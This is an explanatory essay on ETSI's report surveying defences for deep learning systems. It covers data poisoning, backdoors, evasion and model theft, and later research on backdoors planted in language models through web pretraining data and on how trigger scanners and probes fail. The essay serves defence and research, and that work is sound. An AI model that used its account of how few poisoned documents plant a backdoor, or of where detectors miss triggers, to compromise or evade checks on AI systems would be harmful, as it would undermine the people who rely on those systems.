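# ETSI's Mitigation Strategy Report on Securing Artificial Intelligence (GR SAI 005)

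## What the report is and how it classifies attacks and defences

ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Mitigation Strategy Report* (2021), numbered GR SAI 005, is a 31-page survey of ways to defend deep learning systems against attack. Deep learning is the training of many-layered neural networks on large sets of examples, and it is used for image classification, speech recognition and machine translation. These systems have weaknesses that ordinary software lacks. For example, an attacker can corrupt the examples a model learns from, or add noise to a picture of a cat so that the model classifies it as a dog. For the survey, a working group collected the defences that researchers had proposed by early 2021, sorted them by the attack they counter, and noted for many of them their drawbacks and where they fail.

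The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) is a not-for-profit body in Sophia Antipolis, in the south of France, that the EU recognises as a European standards organisation. When it announced the report on 18 May 2021, it had more than 900 member organisations from 65 countries, including companies, research bodies and governments (ETSI, 2021). Its Industry Specification Group on Securing Artificial Intelligence produced the report. According to the report's change log, the group started with a bare outline on 2 April 2020, worked through 21 drafts, and made the last language corrections on 17 February 2021. ETSI published the report in March. A draft from October 2020 had a "gap analysis" clause, presumably on what the known defences left uncovered, but the published version does not.

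### A survey that binds nobody

ETSI's report is a Group Report, which has the least authority of ETSI's document types. It provides information and sets no requirements, so nobody can comply with it or breach it. ETSI reserves "shall" for requirements, and the list of defined verbs at the front of the report omits the word. According to the title page, the report represents the views of the members who took part in the group, and not necessarily those of ETSI's whole membership.

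A Technical Specification contains requirements that a company can claim to meet and an assessor can check. A European Standard does too, but national standards bodies vote on it first and must then adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standard. Following either is voluntary unless a law or a contract requires it.

The report is better described as a technical survey than as a set of guidelines, though some readers have taken it for more than a survey. The entry in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* still uses the wording of a work item, which gives the goal as "to have guidelines" against threats to AI. The published scope replaces that phrase with "a technical survey".

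### The life cycle and the five attacks

The group took its threats from its earlier document, ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Problem Statement* (2020), or GR SAI 004. That document came out in December 2020, when the report was almost fully drafted. The Problem Statement divides the life of a machine learning system into eight stages: data acquisition, data curation, model design, software build, training, testing, deployment and updates. At each stage the group asked what could go wrong with confidentiality (who can see the information), integrity (whether it is accurate and complete) and availability (whether the system works when people need it). For model design and software build, it found only the problems that all software has. It considered training the most critical stage because training fixes the system's baseline behaviour. A second version of ETSI's May announcement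 (2021) also traces the threats to a recent publication by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, but the report's 96 references include no ENISA document.

The report condenses the eight stages into two, development and deployment. In development, data come from one or more sources, called the "data supply chain", and developers may also start from a pretrained model made by someone else. They train the model, then test how well it functions in ordinary use and under deliberate attack. In deployment, the finished model receives inputs and returns outputs. Deployment can also feed back into development in two ways. In online learning, inputs received during use and feedback from users become new training data. In federated learning, many parties hold copies of one model, refine their copies locally and send the refinements back.

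An attack launched during development is a training attack, and an attack launched on a deployed model is an inference attack. "Inference" here only means running a trained model, so the term is much wider than "membership inference", which is one particular attack on privacy. The group distinguishes five types:

- **Poisoning** is tampering with training data so that the trained model performs worse. Spam filters are a typical target, because they have to keep learning from mail that spammers themselves write.
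- **A backdoor** is a hidden behaviour planted in a model. The model works normally on clean inputs and misbehaves when an input contains a particular pattern, the trigger.
- **Evasion** is altering an input so that a deployed model gets it wrong. The altered input is an adversarial example.
- **Model stealing** is obtaining a model's parameters (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), for instance by reading them from a device's memory, or building a substitute from the model's answers to queries.
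- **Data extraction** is learning about the training data by querying the model. Membership inference finds out whether a given record was in the training set. Model inversion works backwards from a prediction to an input that would produce it.

This list is narrower than the Problem Statement in two places. ETSI stressed there that a backdoor attack needs action in both phases, since the attacker plants the backdoor during training and triggers it after deployment. The report classifies backdoors as training attacks, though several of the defences it lists against them only work after deployment. The Problem Statement also described three kinds of poisoning: of the data, of the learning algorithm (as when one party in federated learning sends back manipulated refinements), and of the model, when an attacker replaces the deployed files. The report defines poisoning as data poisoning only,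 so it lists no defence under that heading against a replaced model file.

### Enhancement and model-agnostic defences

The second sorting concerns the model under protection. A model enhancement mitigation modifies it, for example by changing its parameters, removing neurons or altering the loss function (the measure of error that training tries to reduce). A model-agnostic mitigation leaves it as it is and works around it, for instance by filtering what goes in or what comes out. Crossed with the five attacks, the split gives the table at the centre of the report, here in plainer words:

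| Attack | Model enhancement | Model-agnostic |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Improve data quality; remove harmful data; block poisoning during learning | Restore the output |
| Backdoor | Improve data quality; remove harmful data; find triggers in training data; repair the model | Find triggers in inputs; disable triggers; detect backdoored models |
| Evasion | Preprocess data; harden the model; evaluate robustness | Detect adversarial examples; restore the input; restore the output |
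| Model stealing | Manage intellectual property, by watermarking | Limit queries; detect stealing; obscure outputs; fingerprint the model |
| Data extraction | Build privacy into the data; train with privacy | Limit queries; obscure confidence scores |

A hospital that buys a diagnostic model whose internals it cannot access has no way to retrain it, but could still screen the images it feeds in, so the defences in the right-hand column are the relevant ones. The group wanted the split to show whether a defence changes the model in operation, and it does so for most entries.

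The distinction between model enhancement and model-agnostic defences works less well in some cases. An ensemble, in which several models vote on the answer, counts as model-agnostic because the original model stays intact inside the group. But the other models have to be trained, and some of the ensembles in ETSI's survey get their variety from different loss functions or from noise in the training data, which a buyer without training data cannot change. A model-agnostic defence is therefore not necessarily cheap, and the operator cannot always add it afterwards. The ETSI group itself pointed out that online learning also complicates the distinction, because an operator can apply enhancement methods to a deployed model that keeps learning.

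Other entries don't fit the definitions well. Robustness evaluation, which measures how well a model withstands attack, is in the enhancement column, though the report acknowledges that evaluation "does not modify the addressed model". The group seems to have put it there because testing feeds into hardening in a loop of improvement. Protecting the data supply chain is described in nearly the same words in two clauses, but it is classed as an enhancement method in the clause on poisoning and as model-agnostic in the clause on backdoors. The table shows only the first classification. Reducing the colour depth of an image appears in both columns, once as preprocessing and once as a way to detect adversarial examples. In practice, the left-hand column lists what developers do before release, and the right-hand column lists mostly what operators do afterwards. The table has fewer exceptions when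 read this way than under its own definitions.

Clause 4.2 contains an error. It considers the case where nobody can update a deployed model, and concludes that "model-enhancement mitigations are the only mitigations possible". The report defines those as mitigations that change the model, so they are the ones this case rules out. The sentence almost certainly should have "model-agnostic", since the next paragraph presents online learning as the special situation in which enhancement becomes possible after deployment. The sentence would still be wrong if it were read as advice to harden such models before release, because filters on inputs and outputs would remain available. The error matters because this passage explains what the classification is for, and anyone who follows it literally will look in the wrong column. ETSI's review in 2021 missed it, and ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence;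 Mitigation Strategy Report* (2024), the reissue of the report, repeats it word for word.

### How the report judges a defence

The report does not grade the defences, either on a scale from experimental to proven or by ranking them within a category. At the start of the part on training attacks, ETSI names three metrics without defining them: model accuracy, mitigation overhead and model robustness. In ordinary terms, these measure whether the model still does its job with the defence in place, how much extra computing the defence takes, and how well the model holds up under attack. The part on inference attacks has no such list, although it also comments on all three.

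The report assesses defences in words, without figures. It describes one method's overhead as "significant" and another's as "negligible", and one method's loss of accuracy as significant and another's as little. A reader cannot tell from this whether a defence doubles the training time or multiplies it by fifty. The entries are also uneven. Some state an assumption and the circumstances in which it fails, which is the most useful thing in the report. Others only repeat the original researchers' finding that their method worked against certain attacks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Success on such sets is rather weak evidence that a defence would work for a model in a factory or a bank.

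In its conclusion, the group warns that most of the approaches come from an academic setting and rest on assumptions that users have to take into account. It also expects particular defences to become less effective as attacks improve, while the general approaches and their rationales remain. This is a reasonable forecast, and it suggests treating the named algorithms as examples of their category. Anyone protecting a real system has to combine defences, but the report notes only that how defences against different attacks interfere with one another is still being actively researched.

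At the time, the attacks, like the defences, came largely from academic research. ETSI observed in the Problem Statement that theoretical attacks on AI systems were plentiful, while practical attacks with enough motivation and impact were less common.

The report covers only deep learning, and most of the methods it describes protect classifiers, which are models that assign an input to one of a fixed set of categories. Many of these methods work only on images. The report does not cover text generators or prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a language model reads so that the model follows them instead of its user's instructions. These omissions are a minor fault in a survey finished in February 2021, but a larger one in the July 2024 edition.

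### The 2024 edition

By then a full Technical Committee, also named Securing Artificial Intelligence, had taken over the work. It reissued the survey as version 1.2.1, following the 1.1.1 of 2021, and made it a Technical Report, TR 104 222, which like a Group Report contains no requirements. The table of contents lists the same numbered clauses, the table of defences has the same entries, and the 96 references are the same. None of the references is later than 2021, so none dates from the years in which language models came into general use. ETSI also added a notice at the front saying it gives no warranty that the document is "technically accurate or sufficient" or that it conforms to any law.

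The most interesting addition is the statement above the table that the mitigations "can serve as measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve or control for attacks". This closely follows Article 15(5) of the AI Act, the EU's regulation on artificial intelligence of 13 June 2024, which calls for "measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks" on high-risk systems, where appropriate. ETSI completed the new edition less than a month later, on 10 July. The match is too close to be chance, although the report does not list the Act among its references.

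The sentence is only modestly useful, because it does not identify which defences prevent an attack and which only detect one, and the table has no column for this. The Act also lists kinds of attack, which partly overlap with the report's five. Data poisoning and adversarial examples are in both. The Act adds "model poisoning", meaning tampering with pretrained components used in training, which the report covers only in part, through its material on backdoors. The Act's list ends with "confidentiality attacks or model flaws". Another small insertion in the 2024 edition describes model stealing as violating "model confidentiality" and data extraction as exploiting "models' vulnerabilities". This looks like an attempt to give each of the Act's last two items a counterpart. If so, it is forced, because the 2021 text had sensibly described data extraction as a violation of data confidentiality.

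Both editions remain in circulation. Scott Cadzow (2025), presenting the committee's work at a workshop of the Polish EU presidency, listed TR 104 222 among its publications. GlobalSpec, a commercial catalogue of standards, still listed ETSI's 2021 edition as "active" and "Most Current" in a copy from June 2026. ETSI converted the Problem Statement in the same way, publishing it as *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Problem Statement* (2025), Technical Report TR 104 221.

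### What ETSI's later standard requires

The same committee set out requirements separately in a Technical Specification, TS 104 223, published in April 2025. After a three-month approval procedure, this became a European Standard, EN 304 223, titled *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). ETSI adopted the standard on 8 December 2025 and gave national bodies until 30 September 2026 to adopt it nationally. Its 13 principles range from training staff to disposing of old models, and it uses "shall" throughout to state requirements.

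Several of the standard's provisions relate to the report's subject. Developers and operators have to ensure that their systems can "withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure" (provision 5.1.2-2). They also have to check and sanitise data and inputs, and repeat this whenever they revise the model in response to user feedback or continuous learning (5.2.1-4.1). Such revisions are what blurred the report's classification. A developer who offers outside customers an API, an interface through which their programs can query the model, has to put controls on it that mitigate attacks, for example a limit on the rate of queries (5.2.2-2).

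None of these provisions names an algorithm from the survey or specifies a level of robustness that would count as withstanding an attack. The report describes statistical methods for finding poisoned records, whereas EN 304 223 assumes that developers will probably discover poisoned public data only after training, "if at all". It requires them to document where such data came from (5.2.4-2), so that they can check later whether a reported attack affects them. It also says that developers and operators should keep their infrastructure under review according to their appetite for risk, and should recognise that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems whatever controls they apply (5.1.3-4). This seems the right lesson to draw, given how many of the surveyed defences fail under some condition, and it is easier to write into a standard than a choice among algorithms would have been.

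EN 304 223 does not include either edition of the report among its 25 references. For attacks and countermeasures, it cites a taxonomy from NIST, the US standards institute, and the list of mitigations in ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the American non-profit MITRE. The 2024 edition of the report is cited in a companion document, ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025), numbered TR 104 128, which gives examples of how to meet each provision of the standard. It is the second of more than 140 entries in the guide's reference list. ETSI describes all of them as useful but not required for conformance, so a company can meet the standard without reading the report.

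Spain's supervisory agency for AI also does not cite the report in its guide to help companies meet the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 (AESIA, 2025). The guide's glossary explains several methods that the report covers, including RONI and TRIM for cleaning training data and STRIP for spotting backdoor triggers. Its bibliography lists the research papers themselves and documents from ENISA and NIST, but none from ETSI.

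The guide, which AESIA last revised on 10 December 2025, is not legally binding. AESIA offers it as help until the harmonised standards are approved. A harmonised standard is one that the European Commission has requested and cited in the EU's Official Journal, and a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the matching part of the Act. Being a European Standard does not by itself give EN 304 223 that effect, and ETSI mentions no request from the Commission in the standard's foreword.

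## Defences against poisoned data and backdoors

The report covers two training attacks, poisoning and backdoors. Poisoning makes a model worse on a broad range of inputs, while a backdoor has no effect until its trigger appears. Attackers often plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data, but they can also alter the parameters of a finished model, in which case cleaning the data doesn't help.

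ETSI considers poisoning easy to detect in testing if the inputs stay similar in kind over time and the developer seldom updates the model. The developer measures accuracy on examples kept out of training, and a poisoned model scores badly. The test set has to be large and representative, and a single overall score can hide a targeted attack. If a classifier with ten equally common classes normally gets 95% of each right, and poisoning cuts one class to 45%, overall accuracy falls only to 90%. Testing each class separately reveals the damage.

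Spam filters, malware scanners and intrusion detection systems don't meet these conditions. Spammers keep changing their messages, so the operator has to keep retraining on new mail. When accuracy drops, the cause may be poisoning or a new style of spam, and the operator can't tell which from last month's test set. The operator also has to keep obtaining trustworthy data instead of doing it once.

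### Cleaning the training data

Data sanitisation means finding and removing training examples that harm a model. The first such method was RONI (reject on negative impact), which ETSI traces to a 2008 paper on spam filters by Blaine Nelson and colleagues. The developer trains the model with and without an example and rejects the example if it lowers performance. Testing 10,000 examples takes 10,000 training runs plus one for comparison, or about 417 days on one machine if each run takes an hour.

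A later method groups the examples by provenance, such as the device or user account they came from, and tests each group as a whole. With 100 groups of 100 examples, the same check takes 101 runs, or a little over four days. The number of runs falls by a factor of roughly the average group size. According to ETSI, the method also gives better results than RONI because it uses additional information. It assumes that examples from one source tend to be either all good or all bad, and that the records of where they came from exist and are correct. An attacker can break these assumptions by slipping a few bad examples into many good sources or by forging the records.

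TRIM avoids testing examples one by one. It was designed for linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of the inputs. The developer first fits the model to a subset of the data, then measures the model's error on every example. The examples with the smallest errors become the new subset, and the developer refits the model, repeating the process until the subset stops changing. Poisoned points should fit badly and drop out of the subset. ETSI rates TRIM's results much higher than RONI's but notes that it does not apply to deep neural networks, which are the report's subject. One likely reason is that a large network can fit poisoned examples as closely as clean ones, so their errors don't stand out.

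Another method transforms each new batch of data and a clean set with functions that depend on a secret key, then compares the two. An attacker who doesn't know the key will presumably find it harder to craft data that pass. But the developer must already have a clean set. Bagging, in which models trained on different samples of the data vote on the answer, has a similar limitation. ETSI remarks that the lack of enough trustworthy data is the fundamental problem in the applications most under threat.

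Gradient shaping needs no extra information about the data. During training, each example produces a gradient, which the training algorithm uses to set the direction and size of its adjustments to the parameters. Poisoned examples have been observed to produce larger gradients than clean ones, pointing in different directions. The developer therefore limits the size of the gradients, which adds almost nothing to the computing time. ETSI calls the results promising for several attacks, but concludes that the method, like others, "cannot thwart strong state-of-the-art attacks". Limiting gradient size has no effect on poisoned examples whose gradients are of ordinary size.

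### Finding backdoors in the data, the model and the input

ETSI also states that the methods for cleaning poisoned data are "effective to stop backdoor attacks". This overstates what RONI can do. RONI rejects examples that make the model perform worse, but a well-made backdoor doesn't reduce performance on clean inputs. Testing by provenance has the same weakness because it applies RONI to groups of examples. Methods aimed at backdoors look for traces of the trigger in the training data, the finished model or the inputs received during use.

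In activation clustering, the developer runs the training examples through the network and records the activity of the neurons in its last hidden layer, just before the output. If some images labelled "speed limit" are really stop signs carrying a trigger and a false label, the network reaches that label using different features, so their activity forms a separate cluster. The developer removes that cluster and retrains the network. Spectral signatures serve the same purpose. The developer finds the direction in which the network's internal representations of the examples vary most, and removes the examples that lie furthest out along it. Both methods assume that poisoned examples are a minority and that their internal representations differ from those of clean examples. ETSI warns that such differences may be specific to the data sets on which researchers observed them.

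Fine-pruning repairs the model without first looking for a trigger. The developer runs clean examples through the model and removes neurons that stay inactive, because some of them may serve only the backdoor. Pruning alone works against attackers who don't expect it, but an attacker who does can build the backdoor into neurons that the model also needs for ordinary inputs. The developer therefore also retrains the remaining network on clean data.

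With Neural Cleanse, the developer tries to reconstruct the trigger. For each class, they search for the smallest change that makes the model assign that class to any image. Making the model label every image a "stop sign" normally takes a large change, but if "stop sign" is the backdoor's target, a small patch may be enough. The developer flags a class whose change is much smaller than the median for all classes, and retrains the model so that the patch loses its effect. The test fails when triggers vary in size, because a large trigger doesn't stand out from the median. An operator who can't retrain the model can still use the test to decide whether to trust it.

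STRIP works on live inputs and doesn't require access to the model's parameters. The operator makes many copies of an incoming image, blends each with a different clean image, and looks at the labels the model gives them. Blending should confuse the model about an ordinary image. A trigger, however, tends to force the same label whatever else is in the picture. The measure of confusion is entropy:

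H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of copies that receive label i. With ten classes, the entropy is 0 bits if every copy gets the same label, and log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, if the labels are evenly spread. If half the copies get one label and the rest are spread evenly over five others, it is about 2.2 bits. The operator sets a threshold and treats inputs below it as suspect. The assumption that a trigger survives blending is, in ETSI's words, "not universal". A trigger that only works on pictures of one kind of object could escape, since blending in other objects may switch it off. Each check also costs many queries to the model.

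Februus covers the region of an image that most influences the model's answer and has a second network paint in a replacement, without first checking whether a trigger is present. The report classes it as model-agnostic, though it needs access to the model and the training data, and a customer who bought the model will rarely have both. Meta Neural Trojan Detection suits such a customer better because it can check a model using only its answers to a fixed set of queries. The defender trains many clean and backdoored models, then trains a classifier to tell them apart by those answers.

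Most of these methods date from 2018 and 2019. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of models that handle images as well as text, still uses spectral signatures, Neural Cleanse, STRIP and fine-pruning as its examples of backdoor defence. Another survey, *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), points out that defences used after training need access to the model's internals and a small set of clean data. STRIP, as ETSI describes it, does not need access to the internals.

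### Training data from the open web

Developers now train large language models on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that an attacker needs roughly the same number of poisoned documents whatever the size of the training set. Researchers had assumed that the attacker would need to control some percentage of the text, so that larger training sets would give some protection. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

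Models of every size learned the backdoor from 250 poisoned documents but not from 100, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Without the trigger, the models wrote normally. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and the study did not determine whether more complicated behaviours need more documents.

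The result doesn't contradict the report's claim about testing, which concerned poisoning that lowers accuracy, but it shows that the claim is of little use against backdoors. Even if a large web corpus is stable and the test set is excellent, the test will miss the backdoor unless it happens to include the trigger. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) compared backdoored language models with clean versions on four standard benchmarks, and average accuracy stayed within about 2.5%. Scores on one benchmark, which measures truthfulness, changed by up to 10% for some backdoors. That change is a useful warning sign, but the researchers detected it by comparison with a matched clean model, which a buyer usually doesn't have.

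Data cleaning fares worse than testing. The poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' study averaged 1,680 tokens (words or pieces of words). If the clean documents were equally long, the largest training set of 260 billion tokens would hold about 155 million documents, and RONI would require a training run for each. It would probably still miss the poisoned ones, because removing one of 250 leaves 249 in the training set. Checking provenance takes less computation, but a reputable source can contain bad pages. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. Documenting provenance, as EN 304 223 requires, helps mainly after someone has reported an attack.

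Activation clustering and spectral signatures are at least practical on smaller datasets, such as those used for fine-tuning (further training that adapts a model to a task). In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested both among 11 defences that work on the data, and none reliably stopped their attack. The test put these two at a disadvantage, however, because every example in the training sets was poisoned unless the researchers stated otherwise, which left no clean majority for the bad examples to stand out from.

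Retraining on clean data, another remedy in the report, has had mixed results. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. They didn't test whether backdoors survive post-training, the later stages that turn a raw language model into an assistant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that backdoors planted through web text survived three successive stages of clean post-training. The researchers still recommend giving less weight to anonymous web text and screening for poison, but they consider monitoring the deployed system's behaviour more practical because nobody can guarantee clean data.

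### Searching finished language models

A defender who cannot rely on testing or cleaning has to examine the model itself. The largest evaluation of methods for doing this comes from TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, started in 2020. Research teams submitted detectors, and evaluators ran them on hidden collections of clean and backdoored models. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) judge that trigger reconstruction, the idea behind Neural Cleanse, was arguably the most successful approach, especially as models grew. Analysing the parameters for statistical oddities was faster but worked best on small models. They also found that detectors easily overfit: they learned the peculiarities of one collection of models and did worse on the next.

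One of their experiments shows that a good detection score can be misleading. They scored detectors on a scale where 1.0 means perfect separation of clean from backdoored models and 0.5 means guessing. In a round with large language models, four detectors scored 1.0, but the evaluators had included only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. On 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the scores varied widely, and the lowest was roughly 0.5. In an earlier round with smaller question-answering models, less reliable backdoors lowered scores by a median of less than 0.05, so they are not always harder to find.

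Reese and colleagues also report false alarms. Clean models can learn shortcuts from their data, such as associating cows with grass, and these resemble planted triggers. They think that removing a backdoor completely without harming the model is still an unsolved problem. The ETSI report's unqualified statement that fine-pruning can restore a backdoored network now looks too confident.

Trigger reconstruction in its original form is also hard to apply to language models. Neural Cleanse runs one search per class, which is manageable for ten classes, but the vocabulary of a modern language model often exceeds 32,000 tokens, as Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. Their scanner, developed at Microsoft, instead uses the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the poisoned examples. The defender samples text from the model under 510 different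 settings, extracts strings that keep recurring, and tests each as a possible trigger. As in STRIP, one sign of a real trigger is that the model's output becomes more predictable. This test has a similar limit to STRIP's, because the drop in entropy is large when the backdoor produces one fixed sentence and smaller when it produces insecure code. The scanner doesn't always need the exact trigger, because part of one is often enough to set off the backdoor. With the insecure-code backdoor, it found a usable trigger for most, but not all, of the six models tested, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

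The scanner looks for a fixed string, but a trigger can also be a subject or a tone. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), researchers built a backdoor that responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter, then drew 512 samples from the model. Only one was related to the backdoor. They used a single sampling setting, so this tests the scanner's premise more than the full scanner. In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, researchers tried to reconstruct such triggers from a model's internals. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

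In ToxScreen, the defender has the model's parameters and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data and no clean copy of the model. This is a more realistic starting point than most tests provide. Hughes and colleagues made about 800 backdoored models from six language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Three methods that search for the trigger by following gradients never found it. They kept finding jailbreaks, strings that make a model drop its refusals whether or not it has a backdoor. A much simpler method did better. It tries some 24,000 candidate tokens one at a time and ranks them by how often they produce the bad behaviour, and it ranked the planted trigger first in 14 of 28 cases. However, the researchers had included the trigger among the candidates and tried each candidate in the position used during training. A real auditor has neither advantage, and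 a list of single tokens would not include a trigger of several words.

The same study tested the assumption behind fine-pruning, that a backdoor occupies its own small part of the network. The researchers pruned the models without the retraining step. For backdoors that switch off refusals, removing half the attention heads (components that relate words to one another) cut the attack's success rate from about 21% to 10%, while the model kept about three quarters of its score on a general knowledge test. For backdoors that turn the model's tone negative, however, pruning half the components damaged both the backdoor and the model's knowledge. Pruning 90% reduced the knowledge score to chance, while the backdoor succeeded more often than before.

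Monitoring the model while it runs has produced better results, but under easier conditions. Reese and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to recognise when a backdoor was active. The median score was 0.993, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. Scores were lower, averaging 0.865, for backdoors whose response could come anywhere after the trigger instead of immediately. The probes were trained on examples containing the real trigger, which a defender normally doesn't have. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites scores above 0.99 for probes trained without the real trigger, but warns that a backdoor trained against a known probe may not leave the same signature.

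## Defences against manipulated inputs

Researchers have mostly studied evasion attacks on image classifiers, where changing each pixel by a few shades can be enough to cause a wrong classification. ETSI divides defences into empirical and provable ones. Empirical defences have withstood the attacks that researchers tried on them, but most fail against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. Provable defences have a mathematical guarantee, but it holds only within a threat model, a precise statement of what the attacker may do. For example, a guarantee against changes of up to 8 shades per pixel does not cover an attacker who rotates the picture. ETSI also warns that the usual measures of change match human perception poorly.

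ETSI still sees a use for defences that adaptive attacks can break. Such attacks take more effort, which makes them "less likely to occur in practice", so a breakable defence may suffice for certain uses. This argument has some merit. Someone who wants to get a picture past a small marketplace's filter will probably crop it or go elsewhere before studying how the filter works. Attacks also tend to be more effective when the attacker knows the target. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) attacked a defended classifier directly, and it got 50.0% of the altered images right. When they prepared the images on a separately trained copy, it got 64.2% right.

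Only the first attacker has to make the effort, which weakens the argument. Once someone publishes the code of an adaptive attack, others can run it. ETSI also doesn't name the use cases or cite evidence about how real attackers behave. The claim seems reasonable where attackers are casual and gain little, but it is a poor basis for protecting a spam filter or a malware scanner, whose attackers profit every time they get through and keep adapting anyway.

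### Adversarial training

Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues expressed it as a problem with two nested parts:

min_θ E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max_{δ∈S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an input, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters, and L the loss. S is the set of permitted changes δ. For CIFAR-10, each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may usually change by at most 8. The inner part finds the change that gives the highest loss for each input. The outer part chooses the parameters that minimise the average of these worst-case losses.

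Nobody can try every permitted change, so developers approximate the inner part with projected gradient descent (PGD). They calculate how the loss responds to each colour value, move every value a small step in the direction that increases the loss, and pull back any value that has gone over the limit:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

where α is the step size and Π is the pulling back. With steps of 2 and a limit of 8, a value that starts at 100 can reach 108 after four steps and then stays there. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single large step instead. It is cheaper, but Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained against it with large changes learned to handle that one attack and had no resistance to PGD.

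A small worst-case loss would guarantee robustness if developers could solve the inner problem exactly, but PGD finds good solutions that aren't necessarily exact. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual images, found that the resulting losses clustered tightly, and conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better. The clustering is good evidence but not proof, so ETSI goes too far when it says that adversarial training "guarantees a certain level of robustness". Its judgement that this level is not sufficient for some applications is sounder.

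In 2017, Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 87.3% of ordinary test images, 56.1% under an FGSM attack, and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. A developer who tested only with FGSM, the weaker attack, would have overestimated the network's accuracy under attack by about ten percentage points. Testing with any particular attack gives only an upper limit on robustness, because a stronger attack may exist.

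*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) is a public ranking of defended classifiers, tested with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. On CIFAR-10, a set of thumbnail-sized pictures in ten categories, an ordinary network in the ranking classifies 94.78% of normal images correctly and 0.00% of attacked ones. The leading model in spring 2026, which dates from 2024, scored 93.68% and 73.71%, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it first in June. After almost a decade of work on such images, the best model still gets more than a quarter of the attacked ones wrong.

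Adversarial training requires a lot of computation. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, who built the leading model, put the computation for a training step with a 10-step attack at nine times that of a normal step in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). They trained on 300 million synthetic images. Single-step training has improved since 2017 but can still collapse without warning. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a fast method that collapsed in half of its training runs. With a safeguard added, the paper reports about 50% accuracy under AutoAttack on a small network in all four runs. A multi-step method did better but took several times as much computation.

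Model hardening also reduces accuracy on normal inputs, although ETSI describes it as keeping accuracy intact. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 hardened models with ordinary ones. Where a figure existed for an ordinary model with exactly the same architecture, the hardened models were less accurate on normal images by an average of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, and 8.5 on ImageNet, which has larger photographs. The best hardened models lose less accuracy. The RobustBench leader is only about one point below the ordinary network in the same list, though the leader is larger and had far more training data.

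### What limits adversarial training

More computing alone is unlikely to close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues trained models of many sizes on data sets of varying size and quality, and extrapolated from the results to predict that robustness on CIFAR-10 levels off near 90%. They estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors of the time. Their own model took just over 10²¹ operations.

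They also estimated, from a small study, that people classify only about 90% of the attacked images correctly. Some alterations had changed the picture so much that the original label no longer fitted. If this is true of about 10% of the images, some 16 percentage points of the leading model's 26% failure rate are real failures.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a geometric explanation for adversarial examples. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so it can vary in 3,072 independent directions. They generated images that an ordinary network assigns to one class with more than 90% confidence, and found that these images vary in about 3,060 directions. Real photographs of one class vary in about 10, by the same measure. The region the network classifies as "cat" therefore fills so much of the space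 that almost any picture, including one of a dog, lies close to it.

Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions were more robust, as this explanation predicts. Even in the most robust networks, the dimension of these regions was far from the range of natural images. The evidence from trained networks is a correlation, and the link between dimension and distance has been derived only for idealised shapes. Still, the explanation would account for why a decade of adding adversarial examples to training data has had only limited success.

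Robustness to one kind of change also doesn't reliably carry over to another. In a demonstration that Croce and colleagues publish with their software, an ordinary network correctly classified 74.4% of 1,000 images with heavy artificial fog, while three adversarially trained networks got between 22.0% and 38.8%. Adversarial training helps on average across many types of image corruption, but a developer concerned about fog has to test for it specifically.

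### Filtering and transforming inputs

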